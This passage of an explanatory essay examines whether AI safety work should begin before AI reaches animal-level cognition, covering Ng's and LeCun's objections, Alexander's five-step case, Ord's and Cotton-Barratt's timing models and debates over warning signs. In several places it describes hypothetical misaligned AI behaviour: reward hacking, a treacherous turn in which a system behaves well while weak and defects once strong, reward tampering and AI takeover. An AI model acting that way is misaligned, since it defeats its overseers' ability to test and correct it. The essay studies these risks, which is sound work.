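# Whether AI safety work should begin before AI reaches animal-level cognition

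## The question and the argument for starting early

AI safety work is research and policy work that aims to prevent serious harm from AI systems. Much of it concerns alignment, which means making an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend. Some safety work deals with products people already use, but the most disputed part concerns future human-level AI, which could do roughly the full range of human intellectual work, and the more capable systems that might follow. In the mid-2010s, when no such AI existed, people who urged preparation for it were often told that the work could wait because machines were not yet as smart as rats.

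The worry applied even to machines that don't hate people. *Reply to LeCun on AI safety* (Muehlhauser, 2016) quotes a short mathematical account of it by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. Russell says that a system optimising a function of n variables, when its objective depends on only k of them (k < n), will often push the other variables to extreme values, because the objective doesn't constrain them. If people care about one of those variables, the result may be terrible for them even though the machine did exactly what they asked. For example, a delivery scheduler whose only objective is speed may leave drivers no time to sleep.

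Animal-level cognition is the general ability of an animal such as a rat, a cat or a chimpanzee to perceive, learn, plan and act in an unfamiliar world. A chess program in 2016 could beat any human at chess but could do nothing else, whereas a rat in a strange building can find food, remember the way back and avoid predators. In his 2016 *Superintelligence FAQ*, the psychiatrist and essayist Scott Alexander wrote that AI lacked "flexible, cross-domain intelligence".

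The rat serves as a yardstick for animal-level AI because it is a mammal with the same main brain parts as a human at a small fraction of the size, and psychologists have studied its learning for over a century. By 2015 people were already saying that rat-level AI might come soon but human-level AI only long afterwards. In a talk in April 2016, Demis Hassabis, co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, named as a goal "an AI that can do everything a rat can do". His remark prompted a forum post. *Deepmind Plans for Rat-Level AI* argued that a machine that matched a puzzle-solving mammal would be a form of proof that general intelligence needs no undiscovered ingredient. Sceptics could therefore use the rat to show how little anyone had achieved, while those worried about AI could see rat-level ability as the point after which little might remain to discover.

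More recent comparisons use cats. In 2024 Hassabis told Tony Blair that AI as a general system was "still not even at cat intelligence yet", as Tom's Hardware reported in *Current AIs only have the IQ level of a cat*. Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of modern neural networks, also compares AI with cats. In an October 2024 interview covered in Slashdot's *AI Threats 'Complete BS' Says Meta Senior Research*, he said that cats have a mental model of how physical things behave, lasting memory, the ability to plan and some ability to reason, all of which AI lacks. He takes a similar view in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), which holds that current systems do not come close to animals in understanding the physical world or in planning.

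### The view that it was too early

The debate took shape between 2014 and 2016. Google bought DeepMind for $400 million, and DeepMind made an AI ethics board a condition of the sale. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book about AI far above human level. Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk publicly warned about the dangers of AI, and Musk donated $10 million for research on them.

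Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu, thought the alarm was misplaced. In February 2015 he told the journalist Alexis Madrigal, in Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, that he didn't work on the problem of evil AI for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. People might one day settle Mars, overcrowd it and die from pollution there, he said, but it was "just not productive to work on that right now". He thought evil AI might be hundreds or thousands of years away, so far off that he did not know how to work on it productively.

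Ng's Mars comparison combines two claims, that the danger is distant and that nobody can do anything useful about it yet. The first can be true without the second. An asteroid due in eighty years is distant, but astronomers can track it now. Ng also wanted attention to go to job losses instead, since he expected smart machines to displace workers faster than industrialisation had. He repeated the comparison in March 2016, the day after DeepMind's program AlphaGo won its first game against the Go champion Lee Sedol. *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* (Higginbotham, 2016) reports that he did not object to committees studying the risk, so long as he did not have to sit on one. He wanted to talk about retraining and a basic income.

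In a February 2016 post, which Muehlhauser reproduces, LeCun, then at Facebook, called an AI apocalypse extremely unlikely and put any risk at least "another few decades" off. He wrote that a robot could take over the world only through a series of stupid design errors, like building a car with a 1,000-horsepower engine, no off switch and no brakes. In 2023 he made his best-known comparison, likening worrying about AI safety to worrying about turbojet safety in 1920. In a version TechSpot quotes from the same year, he used 1930 instead and explained that nobody had invented the turbojet by then, just as nobody has invented human-level AI. In Time's *Yann LeCun* he adds that airliners became safe through decades of fine tuning. He says anyone can imagine hundreds of ways for a jet engine to blow up, but designing a reliable one takes expertise.

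Muehlhauser, who had run the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an alignment nonprofit, replied to the 2016 post. He wrote that its estimate of a few decades was probably right, and that he and Bostrom had been saying so all along. Ng did expect a wait of centuries, but LeCun and his critics had similar timelines. They disagreed about whether a few decades is a long time, and about whether engineers would be able to see AI systems fail in tests before anyone's life depended on them.

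### Alexander's five steps

In May 2015 a commenter challenged Alexander to give the short version of the case for taking AI risk seriously. He answered with five steps, which run roughly as follows:

1. Unless humanity destroys itself first, it will eventually create human-level AI.
2. Progress will not stop there, and will eventually produce AI far above human level.
3. Such AI will in time overpower humanity so thoroughly that human survival will depend on its alignment.
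4. People can do useful research now that improves the chances of solving alignment.
5. Since they can start now, they probably should, because it is unwise to wait until the need is obvious.

Alexander put his confidence above 95% for each of the first three steps and at about 50% for each of the last two. If each figure is conditional on the steps before it, multiplying them gives 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 21%. Alexander did not do this calculation, and his estimates may be too casual to support it. He was nearly certain that the problem would arrive, but much less sure that anyone could do anything about it in 2015. He thought that was enough, given what was at stake and how little anyone was spending. By his estimate, one boxer had just earned ten times as much from a single fight as the world had ever spent on AI risk.

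His commenters mostly objected to starting safety work so early rather than to his long-range predictions. They imagined Alan Turing trying to solve computer hacking in 1945. He might have advised people to lock their punch cards in a box where German spies could not read them. The commenters asked whether AI safety work done in 2015 would look any better in hindsight.

Alexander answered that the early task was to find out what sort of problem it would be, not to write the code for a future machine. He argued that some problems affect broad classes of minds, whatever their design. People with electrodes in certain reward areas of the brain will press a button that stimulates those areas thousands of times an hour and neglect everything else. A machine that learns from a reward signal has the same weakness once it can reach the signal. Alexander recalled, though he couldn't find the source,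 a program that bred code by scoring it and ended up with code that had set its own score absurdly high. Researchers now use the term reward hacking for cases where a system scores well on the measure that guides its training without doing what its makers wanted the measure to capture. He also gave the examples of an agent that weighs every promise by its probability times its reward, and so will obey any stranger who promises a large enough reward, and an agent that follows orders to the letter, and so may carry out an order to bring world peace by killing everyone.

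These examples show that people could identify problems early, but not that they could solve them early. Alexander admitted that the answers so far were at a much lower technical level than the big questions.

Alexander gave three reasons for the last step of his argument, that the work should not be left to better-informed successors. First, a design may behave well while the system is weak and fail once it is strong, so tests on the weak version can mislead. Bostrom had called this the treacherous turn. Alexander illustrated it with heroin, which affects rats much as it affects humans. Animals never evolved a defence against it, because for hundreds of millions of years none was clever enough to make it. Second, he feared that AI might pass from human level to far above it within days or months, too fast for exhaustive testing. Third, the work might take longer than the time available.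 A survey of AI researchers gave 2040 as the median date for human-level AI, which was 25 years away, and philosophers had already been puzzling for 345 years over Pascal's wager, a close relative of the problem of the extravagant promise.

A year later, in the FAQ, he took up the rat directly. The second question opens with "AIs aren't as smart as rats, let alone humans" and goes on to ask whether it is not too early to worry. His answer begins with the word "Maybe". He grants that no AI in the world could pass a first-grade reading comprehension test. What he disputes is that this makes anyone safe, and the dispute turns on takeoff, the passage of AI from below human level to far above it. If takeoff is slow and lasts for decades or centuries, he concedes, planning in 2016 really is as silly as planning for a crowded Mars, because later generations will see the problem coming and have far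 more to meet it with. If takeoff is fast, they will not have the time. (He also worked out how fast a Martian colony would fill up, and the sum does not favour waiting.)

### The case as premises

Alexander's critics denied that anyone should act yet on the possibility that AI might one day surpass people, though few denied the possibility itself. The case for acting before AI reaches animal-level cognition rests on five premises, each of which must be judged by a different kind of evidence.

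1. Brains differ mainly in scale. On this view a human brain is largely an enlarged version of a simpler mammal's, and scaling could take a machine from rat to human. Scaling means making a brain or an AI system larger, or training it longer, without changing its basic design. Neuron counts test the claim about brains, and experiments with larger and larger AI models test the claim about machines. Ng offered a reason for doubt in 2015: translation programs had read more parallel English and Chinese text than any person could in a lifetime and still translated far worse, so the human learning algorithm must be very different.

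2. Nobody knows where the dangerous threshold lies. A complexity threshold is a level of size or organisation below which a given mental ability is absent and above which it appears. Animal behaviour bears on this, and so do records of abilities that turn up abruptly as AI models grow. In *Superintelligence 29*, a 2015 online discussion of Bostrom's book, one participant found Ng's position "somewhat reasonable" but saw a gap in it. Overpopulation on Mars would have clear signs. The moment at which technical safety work becomes feasible might have none, and might come too late.

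3. The step from animal to human level may be short. The evolutionary record is the main witness, since our ancestors took far longer to get from something like a rat to something like a chimpanzee than from there to us. The speed of past progress in machines matters too, as do researchers' forecasts.

4. Useful work is possible now. Here the best evidence is historical: what became of the research that people did begin early, and whether anyone later used it. Models of timing help to say which kinds of work gain from an early start.

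5. The cost is small beside the stakes. Budgets and staff numbers settle part of this. The rest depends on what the same people would otherwise have done, and on how likely a catastrophe is, for which the evidence is mostly surveys of expert opinion.

The argument depends on some premises more than others. If useful work is impossible, the argument fails whatever is true of brains. If human brains differ from rat brains in design as well as size, it is weaker but survives, because a job that takes forty years needs an early start even when the deadline is fifty years away. The claims about scale and thresholds are also in some tension, since there will be plenty of warning if abilities grow smoothly with size and machines grow slowly. The work is urgent only if abilities increase quickly or jump at a threshold that is hard to see in advance, and each possibility needs its own evidence.

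Critics raise three objections to starting early. The first concerns tractability, or how much progress a given amount of extra work is likely to produce. They argue that nobody can make a machine safe without knowing how it will work. The second is that the evidence for catastrophe is speculative. Ng said in September 2026, in NDTV's *Much More Science Fiction Than Science*, that fears of extinction are based more on fiction than on science. The third is opportunity cost, the value of the best other use of the same money, people or attention, which critics would rather devote to harms already in sight.

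In November 2026 the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpoge, working with the company's AI model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. LeCun replied to the celebrations in a post, reprinted in NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026), saying that robots still cannot match an eight-year-old, "and let's not talk about cats". Ng still calls talk of extinction ridiculous, but in NDTV Profit's *A Ridiculous Statement For Any Business To Make* (2026) he describes keeping AI systems under control as "important engineering work". The old question is still relevant even though AI systems have changed since 2015, because it is about when to prepare for a technology that does not yet exist. We can now check the reasoning of 2015 against eleven years of events.

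## Models of when early work pays

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, an essay from July 2014, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord asks how doing different kinds of work decades ahead raises or lowers their value. He considers threats that could kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's prospects, with AI as his running example. When Ng and his critics later argued about whether to start AI safety work or put it off, they treated it as a single job.

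### What to start and what to leave

Ord's reason for waiting is nearsightedness, meaning that the further away a threat is, the harder it is to tell what form it will take, how likely it is and how best to tackle it. He imagines a researcher who spends ten years trying to make self-improving AI safer. She may learn afterwards that AI wasn't the biggest danger, that she had picked a minor part of the problem, that mainstream AI researchers would have solved it anyway, or that she should have worked on regulation. Ord doesn't blame her for failing to foresee this, but he thinks she could have avoided the risk of such bad luck by starting later. If this were the only consideration, an hour of safety work would be worth more the later it came.

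Some kinds of work, however, are more useful when done early. Course setting means finding out whether the effort is heading in the right direction. A movement that is training specialists for the wrong problem is better off discovering this in its second year than in its twentieth. Self-improvement is anything that makes a person or an organisation lastingly more capable with little upkeep, such as a degree or political influence. Growth means using labour now to get more labour later. Money invested in the stock market might buy twice as much labour after two or three decades, and recruitment can do far better. Ord thinks one early hour of movement building could well yield a hundred hours of later work. He adds that growth levels off once the people who are easiest to interest have joined, and that a movement that grows too fast may lose its values or collapse.

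The last of Ord's reasons for an early start is serial depth, the number of research steps that people must do one after another. Hiring more builders doesn't let them put up the tenth floor of a skyscraper before the ninth. Suppose the longest chain of steps in alignment research takes 25 years. Researchers can just finish if human-level AI is 26 years away, but if it is 24 years away, hiring more of them won't get the work done in time. Soares treats serial time as a critical resource for this reason in *A note about differential technological development*. Ord was less sure of serial depth than of anything else on his list. The business examples he knew of had lead times of a couple of years at most, which wouldn't justify starting decades ahead. Alexander's example of Pascal's wager suggests much longer chains, but only a few people thought about that puzzle now and then over the centuries,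 so it is poor evidence that the steps had to take that long.

Ord roughly estimated the size of these effects. He thought that when human-level AI was perhaps 25 to 35 years off, specific research could quite plausibly have less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later. Labour spent on growth, or on finding a better direction, could quite plausibly have ten times as much value. If he was measuring both against the same later hour of work, an hour spent on growth or direction in 2014 could have been worth a hundred times as much as an hour of specific research. He offered no data for either figure.

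Like Ng, Ord expected most technical work on a distant machine to be misdirected, but he drew a different conclusion. Recruiting, fundraising and choosing a direction all need lead time, and they can be done without knowing the machine's design. He also made exceptions for some early technical research. People might need it to learn whether the risk was credible, to make the subject respectable enough for mainstream academics to join, or to keep supporters interested, because he thought a movement would struggle to survive on abstractions. In each case the research is valuable mainly for its effect on later work, and its own results may be of little use.

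Ord mentioned that later researchers might do the same work more easily with better tools. This reason for delay has grown stronger since, because AI agents have become such tools. *Should we just wait for research systems/models to get better?* suggests that safety researchers who face six months or a year of heavy engineering might write a detailed proposal, leave the building to future AI agents, and turn to something they can do now. This is sensible advice for an existing field, but it depends on somebody knowing enough to write the proposal, so it gives little support to postponing all safety work until AI reaches animal-level cognition.

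### A problem of unknown difficulty

Ord ended by hoping for quantitative models, and *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) supplied two. Owen Cotton-Barratt, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, accepted most of Ord's analysis but thought that uncertainty about when human-level AI would arrive strengthened the case for direct research. Only the people of 2015 could have prepared for it if it came early, whereas many others would also have the chance if it came late.

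He began with what it means not to know how hard a problem is. In an earlier post, Cotton-Barratt contrasted giving every child a laptop, where planners can estimate the cost fairly well, with building an economical fusion reactor or writing down a precise description of human values, where nobody knows the cost even to the nearest factor of ten. He supposed that such a problem gives way completely once people have spent a certain amount on it, and not at all before. Since nobody knows the amount, he spread the probability evenly across the orders of magnitude between a lowest plausible cost, a, and a highest plausible cost, b. The chance that people have solved the problem after spending x is then:

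chance of success = ln(x/a) / ln(b/a)

If a is 100 researcher-years and b is 100,000, then 1,000 researcher-years of work gives a one-in-three chance of success, and 10,000 gives two in three. Each doubling adds about ten percentage points, whether from 200 to 400 or from 20,000 to 40,000. The probability of success is therefore linear in the logarithm of resources.

The value of one more researcher-year is the slope of that curve:

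marginal chance of success = 1 / (x × ln(b/a))

One more researcher-year has about a 1 in 6,900 chance of making the difference if the total is 1,000 researcher-years, and about a 1 in 69,000 chance if the total is 10,000. Marginal value falls as 1/x, where x is all the work people will do before they need the answer, including work done after the contribution.

Some evidence suggests that research behaves like this. Cotton-Barratt cites Nicholas Rescher, who argued in 1978 that first-rate scientific discoveries arrive at a steady rate while resources for science grow exponentially, as would happen with logarithmic returns. New drug approvals in the United States have also risen roughly in a straight line despite exponentially growing budgets, though that may have other causes. The rule fits some problems poorly. For instance, if engineers already know a slow, expensive way to do the job,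 much of the probability is concentrated at that cost instead of being spread evenly.

### Early AI against late AI

Cotton-Barratt then compared two versions of the safety problem. In S (for soon), people first have to deal with roughly human-level AI within 20 years of 2015, or by 2035. In L (for later), they first have to deal with it between 2035 and 2085. He left out longer timelines because he thought current work would matter less in those cases.

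The value of a little extra work on either problem, v, is the probability that people will face that problem, p, times the probability that the extra work solves it, m:

v(S) = p(S) × m(S)

v(L) = p(L) × m(L)

The 1/x rule supplies m. Let r be the total resources that people will devote to a problem before the deadline, counting only work that turns out to be relevant. Let n be the relevance of a unit of work done now, compared with work done when the AI is nearly there. This is where Ord's nearsightedness enters the formula. Then:

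m(S) = n(S) / r(S)

m(L) = n(L) / r(L)

Dividing one value by the other gives the result:

v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × n(S)/n(L) × r(L)/r(S)

The resources term is inverted because extra work is worth less on a problem that will get plenty of work anyway. Cotton-Barratt dropped the factor ln(b/a), which measures how uncertain people are about the difficulty, because it rarely matters much. Even if the range of possible difficulties spanned six orders of magnitude for one problem and only three for the other, including it would change the answer by a factor of two.

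He also pointed out that the last term should use the average of 1/r, which gives extra weight to cases where hardly anyone does the work. If a problem is equally likely to get 100 or 1,000 researcher-years, the average total is 550, but a marginal contribution is worth as much as if the total were about 180.

He collected estimates from his colleagues at the institute to fill in the formula. Eight of them estimated the odds after a discussion, and he had five estimates of each of the other quantities. The table also includes h, the amount of work already done on each problem, which he needed for his second model.

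| Ratio | What it compares | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p(S)/p(L) | Probability of early AI against late AI | 0.17 | 0.22 | 1.7 |
| n(S)/n(L) | How well people can aim work at each problem now | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| r(L)/r(S) | Total work on the late problem against the early one | 1.4 | 10 | 30 |
| h(L)/h(S) | Past work on the late problem against the early one | 1 | 3 | 10 |

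Multiplying the medians gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3. By these figures, early AI is less than a quarter as likely as late AI, but extra work aimed at it is about three times as valuable, mainly because so few people would have time to do such work.

This bears on the argument that human-level AI was decades away. With the other medians fixed, work on early AI is as valuable as work on late AI if early AI is a fifteenth as likely. LeCun, who put any risk at least a few decades off, might have thought early AI a tenth as likely as late AI, and by the formula, preparing for early AI would still have been 1.5 times as valuable. At a fiftieth as likely, work on late AI would have been more than three times as valuable. The belief that AI will probably come late is therefore a reason to ignore the early case only if the belief is strong enough.

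Cotton-Barratt suspected that people would neglect the possibility of AI arriving early partly because they hate to look silly. Someone who gives early AI a 1% chance and spends twenty years preparing for it will most likely have prepared for something that didn't happen, and in hindsight even the 1% will seem too high. He also thought that a large, confident campaign about imminent AI could discredit the whole subject when the predicted date passed without it.

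### When work attracts more work

The first model treats later effort as unaffected by what people do today. Cotton-Barratt thought this was its most doubtful assumption, because early researchers train students and write papers that draw others in. His second model makes the assumption at the opposite extreme.

Suppose that the total work ever done on a problem, h, grows exponentially, with all the growth coming from the work and attention already there. If somebody adds 1% to the total today, the total will be 1% higher at every later date. Since the chance of success depends on the logarithm of the total, that extra 1% adds the same amount to it whether the deadline is ten years off or fifty. The deadline drops out of the sum. What matters is how large a share one unit of work adds to the existing stock, and that share is 1/h. The ratio becomes:

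v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × h(L)/h(S)

With the medians this is 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, so work on the late problem is about one and a half times as valuable. Cotton-Barratt doubted that growth would be wholly self-sustaining or would continue until the deadline without levelling off, and he noted that both assumptions favour the late problem. He expected the truth to lie between his two models. The growth model matches Ord's view that work on distant AI is useful mainly because it attracts more work, and Cotton-Barratt concluded that people doing such work should design it with that in mind.

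Exponential growth combined with logarithmic returns also makes progress linear over time. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) reaches a similar conclusion less formally. It guesses that diminishing returns, growing numbers of researchers and the growing relevance of work as the deadline approaches together produce roughly steady progress. It also guesses that the chance of an existential catastrophe would have been about 50% if someone had built AI far above human level in 2022, and that each year of alignment research lowers that risk by about one percentage point. On those figures, the risk would still be about 37% if such AI were built in 2035, and starting the research ten years late would leave the risk about ten percentage points higher.

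### How far the numbers can carry

Cotton-Barratt's colleagues gave widely different estimates, and multiplying those estimates together widens the differences. The next table shows the value of work on early AI divided by the value of work on late AI, so figures above 1 favour work on early AI.

| Inputs | First model | Growth model |
|---|---|---|
| All the lowest estimates | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| All the medians | 3.3 | 0.66 |
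| All the highest estimates | 153 | 17 |
| Medians, but with equal odds of early and late AI | 15 | 3 |

The first and third rows are outer limits that combine the most extreme answer to each question. Even so, Cotton-Barratt warned that using one colleague's estimates instead of another's could reverse the conclusion. The colleagues also all worked at an institute devoted to such risks. He concluded only that neither kind of work is several orders of magnitude better than the other, so an unusually good opportunity in either is often better than an average one in the other.

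The equal-odds row reflects how much sooner forecasters now expect AI than they did in 2015. If early and late AI are equally likely, both models favour the early problem. The other inputs still date from 2015, but the tenfold gap in resources has probably narrowed since then, because far more people now work on AI that might arrive soon. If the gap were threefold, the 15 would fall to 4.5.

A larger doubt is whether returns are logarithmic, an assumption that Cotton-Barratt admitted was doing "quite a bit of work". His post on research fields cites a study by Roland Wagner-Döbler, who compared the number of first-rate contributors to a field with the total number of contributors. The relationship was logarithmic in mature fields, but in young ones it followed a square root, which means that returns diminish more slowly. AI safety in 2015 was a very young field. Under a square-root rule,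 marginal value falls as 1/√x, so a tenfold difference in resources changes it by a factor of only about 3.2. The median result of the first model then drops from 3.3 to about 1.04, and the advantage of working on early AI nearly disappears. Nobody knows which curve applies, or whether the field would still be young when the deadline came.

The result is also a ratio, so it can be large even when both numbers in it are tiny. Suppose Ng was right that nobody in 2015 could do anything useful about human-level AI, and that work on either problem had a thousandth of the relevance that Cotton-Barratt's colleagues imagined. Both values of n would shrink by the same factor, and the ratio would still be 3.3. The model therefore cannot show whether early work is tractable.

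The model also can't show that anyone should do safety work instead of something else. Cotton-Barratt assumed that the field has high expected value and asked only how to divide effort within it. He limited the question deliberately, because he could compare two kinds of safety work by how much each reduces existential risk, but had no good way to weigh a small reduction in that risk against more ordinary benefits. A critic could therefore accept the whole derivation and still want the money to go to people losing their jobs.

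### Planning without a date

In 2026, people who work on AI risk still disagree about which arrival date to prepare for, but the dates are closer than they used to be. Forethought's research note *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) compares three scenarios, in which AI research and development becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. It considers only leverage, meaning how much good a given effort does if that scenario comes true, and not how likely each scenario is.

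Forethought adds a term that Cotton-Barratt's formula lacks, for how well the future goes if an AI takeover is prevented. The better that future, the more prevention is worth. Forethought accepts that if AI comes soonest, few others will have prepared and the danger will be greater, which is why many people assume that leverage is greatest then. The note's two estimators, named only as Mia and Will, thought that an arrival in 2027 carried a higher risk of a handful of people seizing power, and that by 2045 authoritarian governments would have more influence over the outcome. Mia rated the future after a 2035 arrival 29% more valuable than the future after a 2027 arrival, and Will rated it 54% more valuable. Both rated 2045 below 2035. On Will's figures, cutting the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario would do as much good as cutting it by about one and a half points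 in the 2027 scenario.

Forethought thinks that experienced researchers and policy specialists who can start immediately may well meet that condition, and so should concentrate on scenarios where AI arrives early. Funders probably don't meet it, because it is hard to spend billions well in two years. The money and people available also grow over time. The effective altruism movement, which has supplied much of the funding for AI safety, has grown by 10 to 25% a year, and eight years at those rates would multiply its resources by two to six. Efforts to improve the future in other ways, such as preventing coups, probably have the most leverage if AI takes more than ten years to arrive.

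The estimators had little confidence in their figures and wrote that they might easily have reached a different ranking on another day. A correction of 30 to 50% is also small compared with the spread in Cotton-Barratt's inputs. Forethought observes that postponing all the work meant for late arrival would have drawbacks, so none of this is a case for waiting. Forethought's middle scenario is 2035, the last year that Cotton-Barratt counted as soon.

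Ord returned to the question in March 2026 with *Broad Timelines*, where he forecasts when AI will be able to take over the world if it were misaligned and will double the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years away. He thinks anyone who takes expert disagreement seriously should hold a similarly wide range and plan for all of it instead of picking a year.

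One consequence is hedging, which means giving early arrival more attention than its probability alone would justify, because the world will be least prepared for it. Ord wants governments, academics and civil society to do more of this. He suspects that people who already work on AI risk may have gone too far and begun to bet on early arrival. He illustrates the mistake with his own decision about whether to write another book, which would need about five years to have an effect. He sees a one-in-five chance that transformative AI arrives before then, so the book keeps about 80% of its value. In an interview with Rob Wiblin, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), he allows that a five-year project might lose as much as half its expected value, but if it would otherwise do ten times as much good as a quick project, it still does five times as much.

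His advice has shifted since 2014, when he expected most direct research to be premature. He now says AI safety is probably more neglected today than it will be later, which makes direct work done now more valuable, and that this can outweigh the risk of finishing too late. He also warns against tailoring plans to the present, because by 2035 other companies may lead the field and voters may see AI very differently. He doesn't expect each person to prepare for every date. He thinks people who can achieve something immediately should do so, and those with a rare chance to build an institution over ten years should take it.

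Some commenters on *Broad Timelines* thought he had the balance wrong. One argued that most people should focus on early arrival, partly because work done for that case usually remains useful if AI comes late, while the reverse is less often true. Another denied that the safety community was hedging well and argued that more researchers should be trying to gain time, because they are less likely to solve alignment if time is short.

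Ord is more critical of officials who treat uncertainty as a reason to change nothing. He compares them to a mayor who hears that a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year but doesn't prepare because the experts also think it may not erupt. He thinks waiting for the experts to agree is no better, because they probably won't agree until the events are upon them, when only the crudest responses will be left.

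## Unknown thresholds and the plan to wait for a warning sign

People disagree about what an early sign of danger from AI would look like, whereas the mayor in Ord's example knows which mountain to watch. Those who want to start safety work early argue that nobody knows where the dangerous threshold lies, so nobody can promise that all AI below the level of a rat or a chimpanzee is safe. Their opponents reply that people will see signs of trouble in time to act.

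### How much warning a sign gives

Waiting for a warning sign makes sense if there is enough time to prepare between the sign and the danger. Suppose first that abilities grow smoothly. In the *Superintelligence FAQ*, Alexander invents an intelligence scale on which a rat scores 10, a chimpanzee 30, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. If machines gain two points a year, they take 45 years to get from rat to average person and another 50 to reach Einstein. He thinks this scale greatly exaggerates the differences between people. On a second scale, which he considers closer to the biology, a rat scores 30, a chimpanzee 60, an average person 98 and Einstein 100. At the same rate, machines take 34 years to get from rat to average person and one more to reach Einstein.

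Alexander concluded that people who wait for human-level AI may have a year left. By his figures, people who wait for rat-level AI have much longer, with 34 years even on the second scale. On a smooth path, starting work at rat-level AI is too late only if the work takes more than a generation or progress speeds up along the way.

Now suppose there is a threshold and everybody knows where it is. This is the situation in Alexander's sum about Mars, which he offered as a reply to Ng. The planet can hold 10 billion people, 100 colonists arrive, and their number doubles every 20 years. They agree not to worry about overpopulation until Mars is 75% full. Alexander has them reach that point after 458 years and the limit after 464, which leaves six years to solve the problem. These figures are wrong. The time the colony takes to grow to N people is:

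years = 20 × log₂(N / 100)

It therefore reaches 7.5 billion after about 523 years and 10 billion after about 532, which leaves about eight years. That is still far too little time, so his point holds.

The calculation's second lesson is more favorable to Ng. The warning time depends only on the doubling time and on how full the planet is when the alarm goes off. An alarm at half full gives 20 years, at a tenth full 66 years, and at a hundredth full 133 years. With the alarm set at a hundredth full, the Martians could ignore overpopulation for almost four centuries and still have more than a century to deal with it. Their mistake was setting the alarm too late, and they could have set it earlier because they knew both the limit and the growth rate.

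The colonists can't wait for a warning sign if they don't know how many people Mars can hold. Suppose they believe the limit is 10 billion, but it is really 1 billion. An alarm set for 7.5 billion would go off 58 years after the planet filled up, if they survived that long. An unknown threshold is dangerous for this reason even if machine abilities grow gradually, just as a steadily rising river can suddenly flood a town when it tops its bank. Whether those abilities will appear suddenly is a question for experiments.

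### When ignorance is a reason to act

Not knowing where a threshold lies does not by itself justify precaution. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), the economist imagines asking people in the year 1000 to work on nuclear war or on privacy from the police. He argues that it would have been silly for them to start, even though they had no idea when such problems would arise. He adds that a field is worth building only shortly before people need it.

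For an unknown threshold to support an early start, there must be a real chance that it is near, and people who start late must be likely to fail. A rough test is whether:

q × s × L > C

Here q is the chance that the danger arrives before people who waited for a sign could finish preparing, s is the share of that danger that early work would remove, L is the loss if things go wrong, and C is the extra cost of starting now. If q is 5% and s is 2%, early work is worth up to a thousandth of L. If either q or s is zero, early work is worth nothing, however large L is. For the medieval arms controllers, both were zero.

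Hanson shows how much q depends on the way progress arrives. Suppose the expected wait for human-level AI is 200 years. If it depends on one great discovery that could come at any time, the chance is 0.5% each year, or about 10% over the next twenty years, and he agrees that this would be a reason to act. If it needs thousands of small advances, it will take 200 years, give or take about 10%, and the next twenty are safe. Hanson calls the first kind of progress lumpy and thinks it is rare. The best locomotives since about 1800 improved mostly in small steps, and the most cited papers in any academic field account for a fairly small share of its citations.

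But small steps are reassuring only if we know roughly how many remain. Hanson relied on experienced AI researchers, who he said largely agreed that human-level AI was not close, and he put it at least a century away. Seven years later, Ord's median date for AI capable of taking over was 2038. Hanson may still be right that innovation rarely comes in large jumps, but his argument for waiting also depended heavily on his estimate of how far away human-level AI was, which few people would now defend.

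### Why no alarm may sound

In October 2017 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published the essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*. He observed that a fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke coming from under a door. It is useful because everybody hears it and knows that everybody else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for walking out. In a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, students in a room filling with smoke reacted 75% of the time when alone, but only 10% of the time when sitting with two actors who pretended not to care.

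Yudkowsky expected the signs of human-level AI to always be open to dispute, so people who need an agreed signal will keep waiting. MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) quotes his description of the result: "Not act until it's too late to help much, in the best case".

He also doubted that experts would know when the time was near. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, but they flew two years later. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he ran the first reactor. At a conference, most members of a panel of well-known AI researchers agreed that human-level AI was very far off. Yudkowsky then asked the panel to name the least impressive thing they were confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them tentatively answered. One said a robot would not be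 able to empty a dishwasher without breaking anything, and the other said no program would score 80 or 90% on Winograd schemas, short puzzles about what a pronoun refers to.

The Wright and Fermi examples are hand-picked. Engineers have also long said that fusion power is a few decades away, and anyone who prepared for it in 1960 prepared too soon. But the Wright and Fermi examples do support the idea that not seeing how to do something feels much the same two years before a breakthrough as fifty years before it, so an expert's sense of how far off a breakthrough is makes a poor warning sign.

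People soon disagreed about whether warning signs had already appeared. *Taking AI Risk Seriously* (2018) said "that time has come" for readers who had been waiting for concrete events before worrying. Part of its evidence was AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that had learned Go without studying human games. In 2019, Hanson judged the original AlphaGo no more unusual than other advances in seventy years of computing.

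Alexander's worry about the treacherous turn adds a further difficulty. He predicted that an AI at the level of a dog would not learn to tamper with its own reward, and that one at human level might not either, but that one far above human level could. He compared this to a person told to make peace, who may do best to become a skilled negotiator, whereas someone with several thousand nuclear weapons could rely on the weapons instead. If Alexander was right, people would learn very little from years of safe operation at dog level about how more capable AIs would behave.

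### The case for watching and waiting

Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, thought that people could choose their warning signs in advance. *Response to Oren Etzioni's "How to know if artificial intelligence is about to destroy civilization"* (2020) reprints his article from MIT Technology Review and argues with it almost paragraph by paragraph. Etzioni called his signs canaries, after the birds that warned miners of bad air, and he named four:

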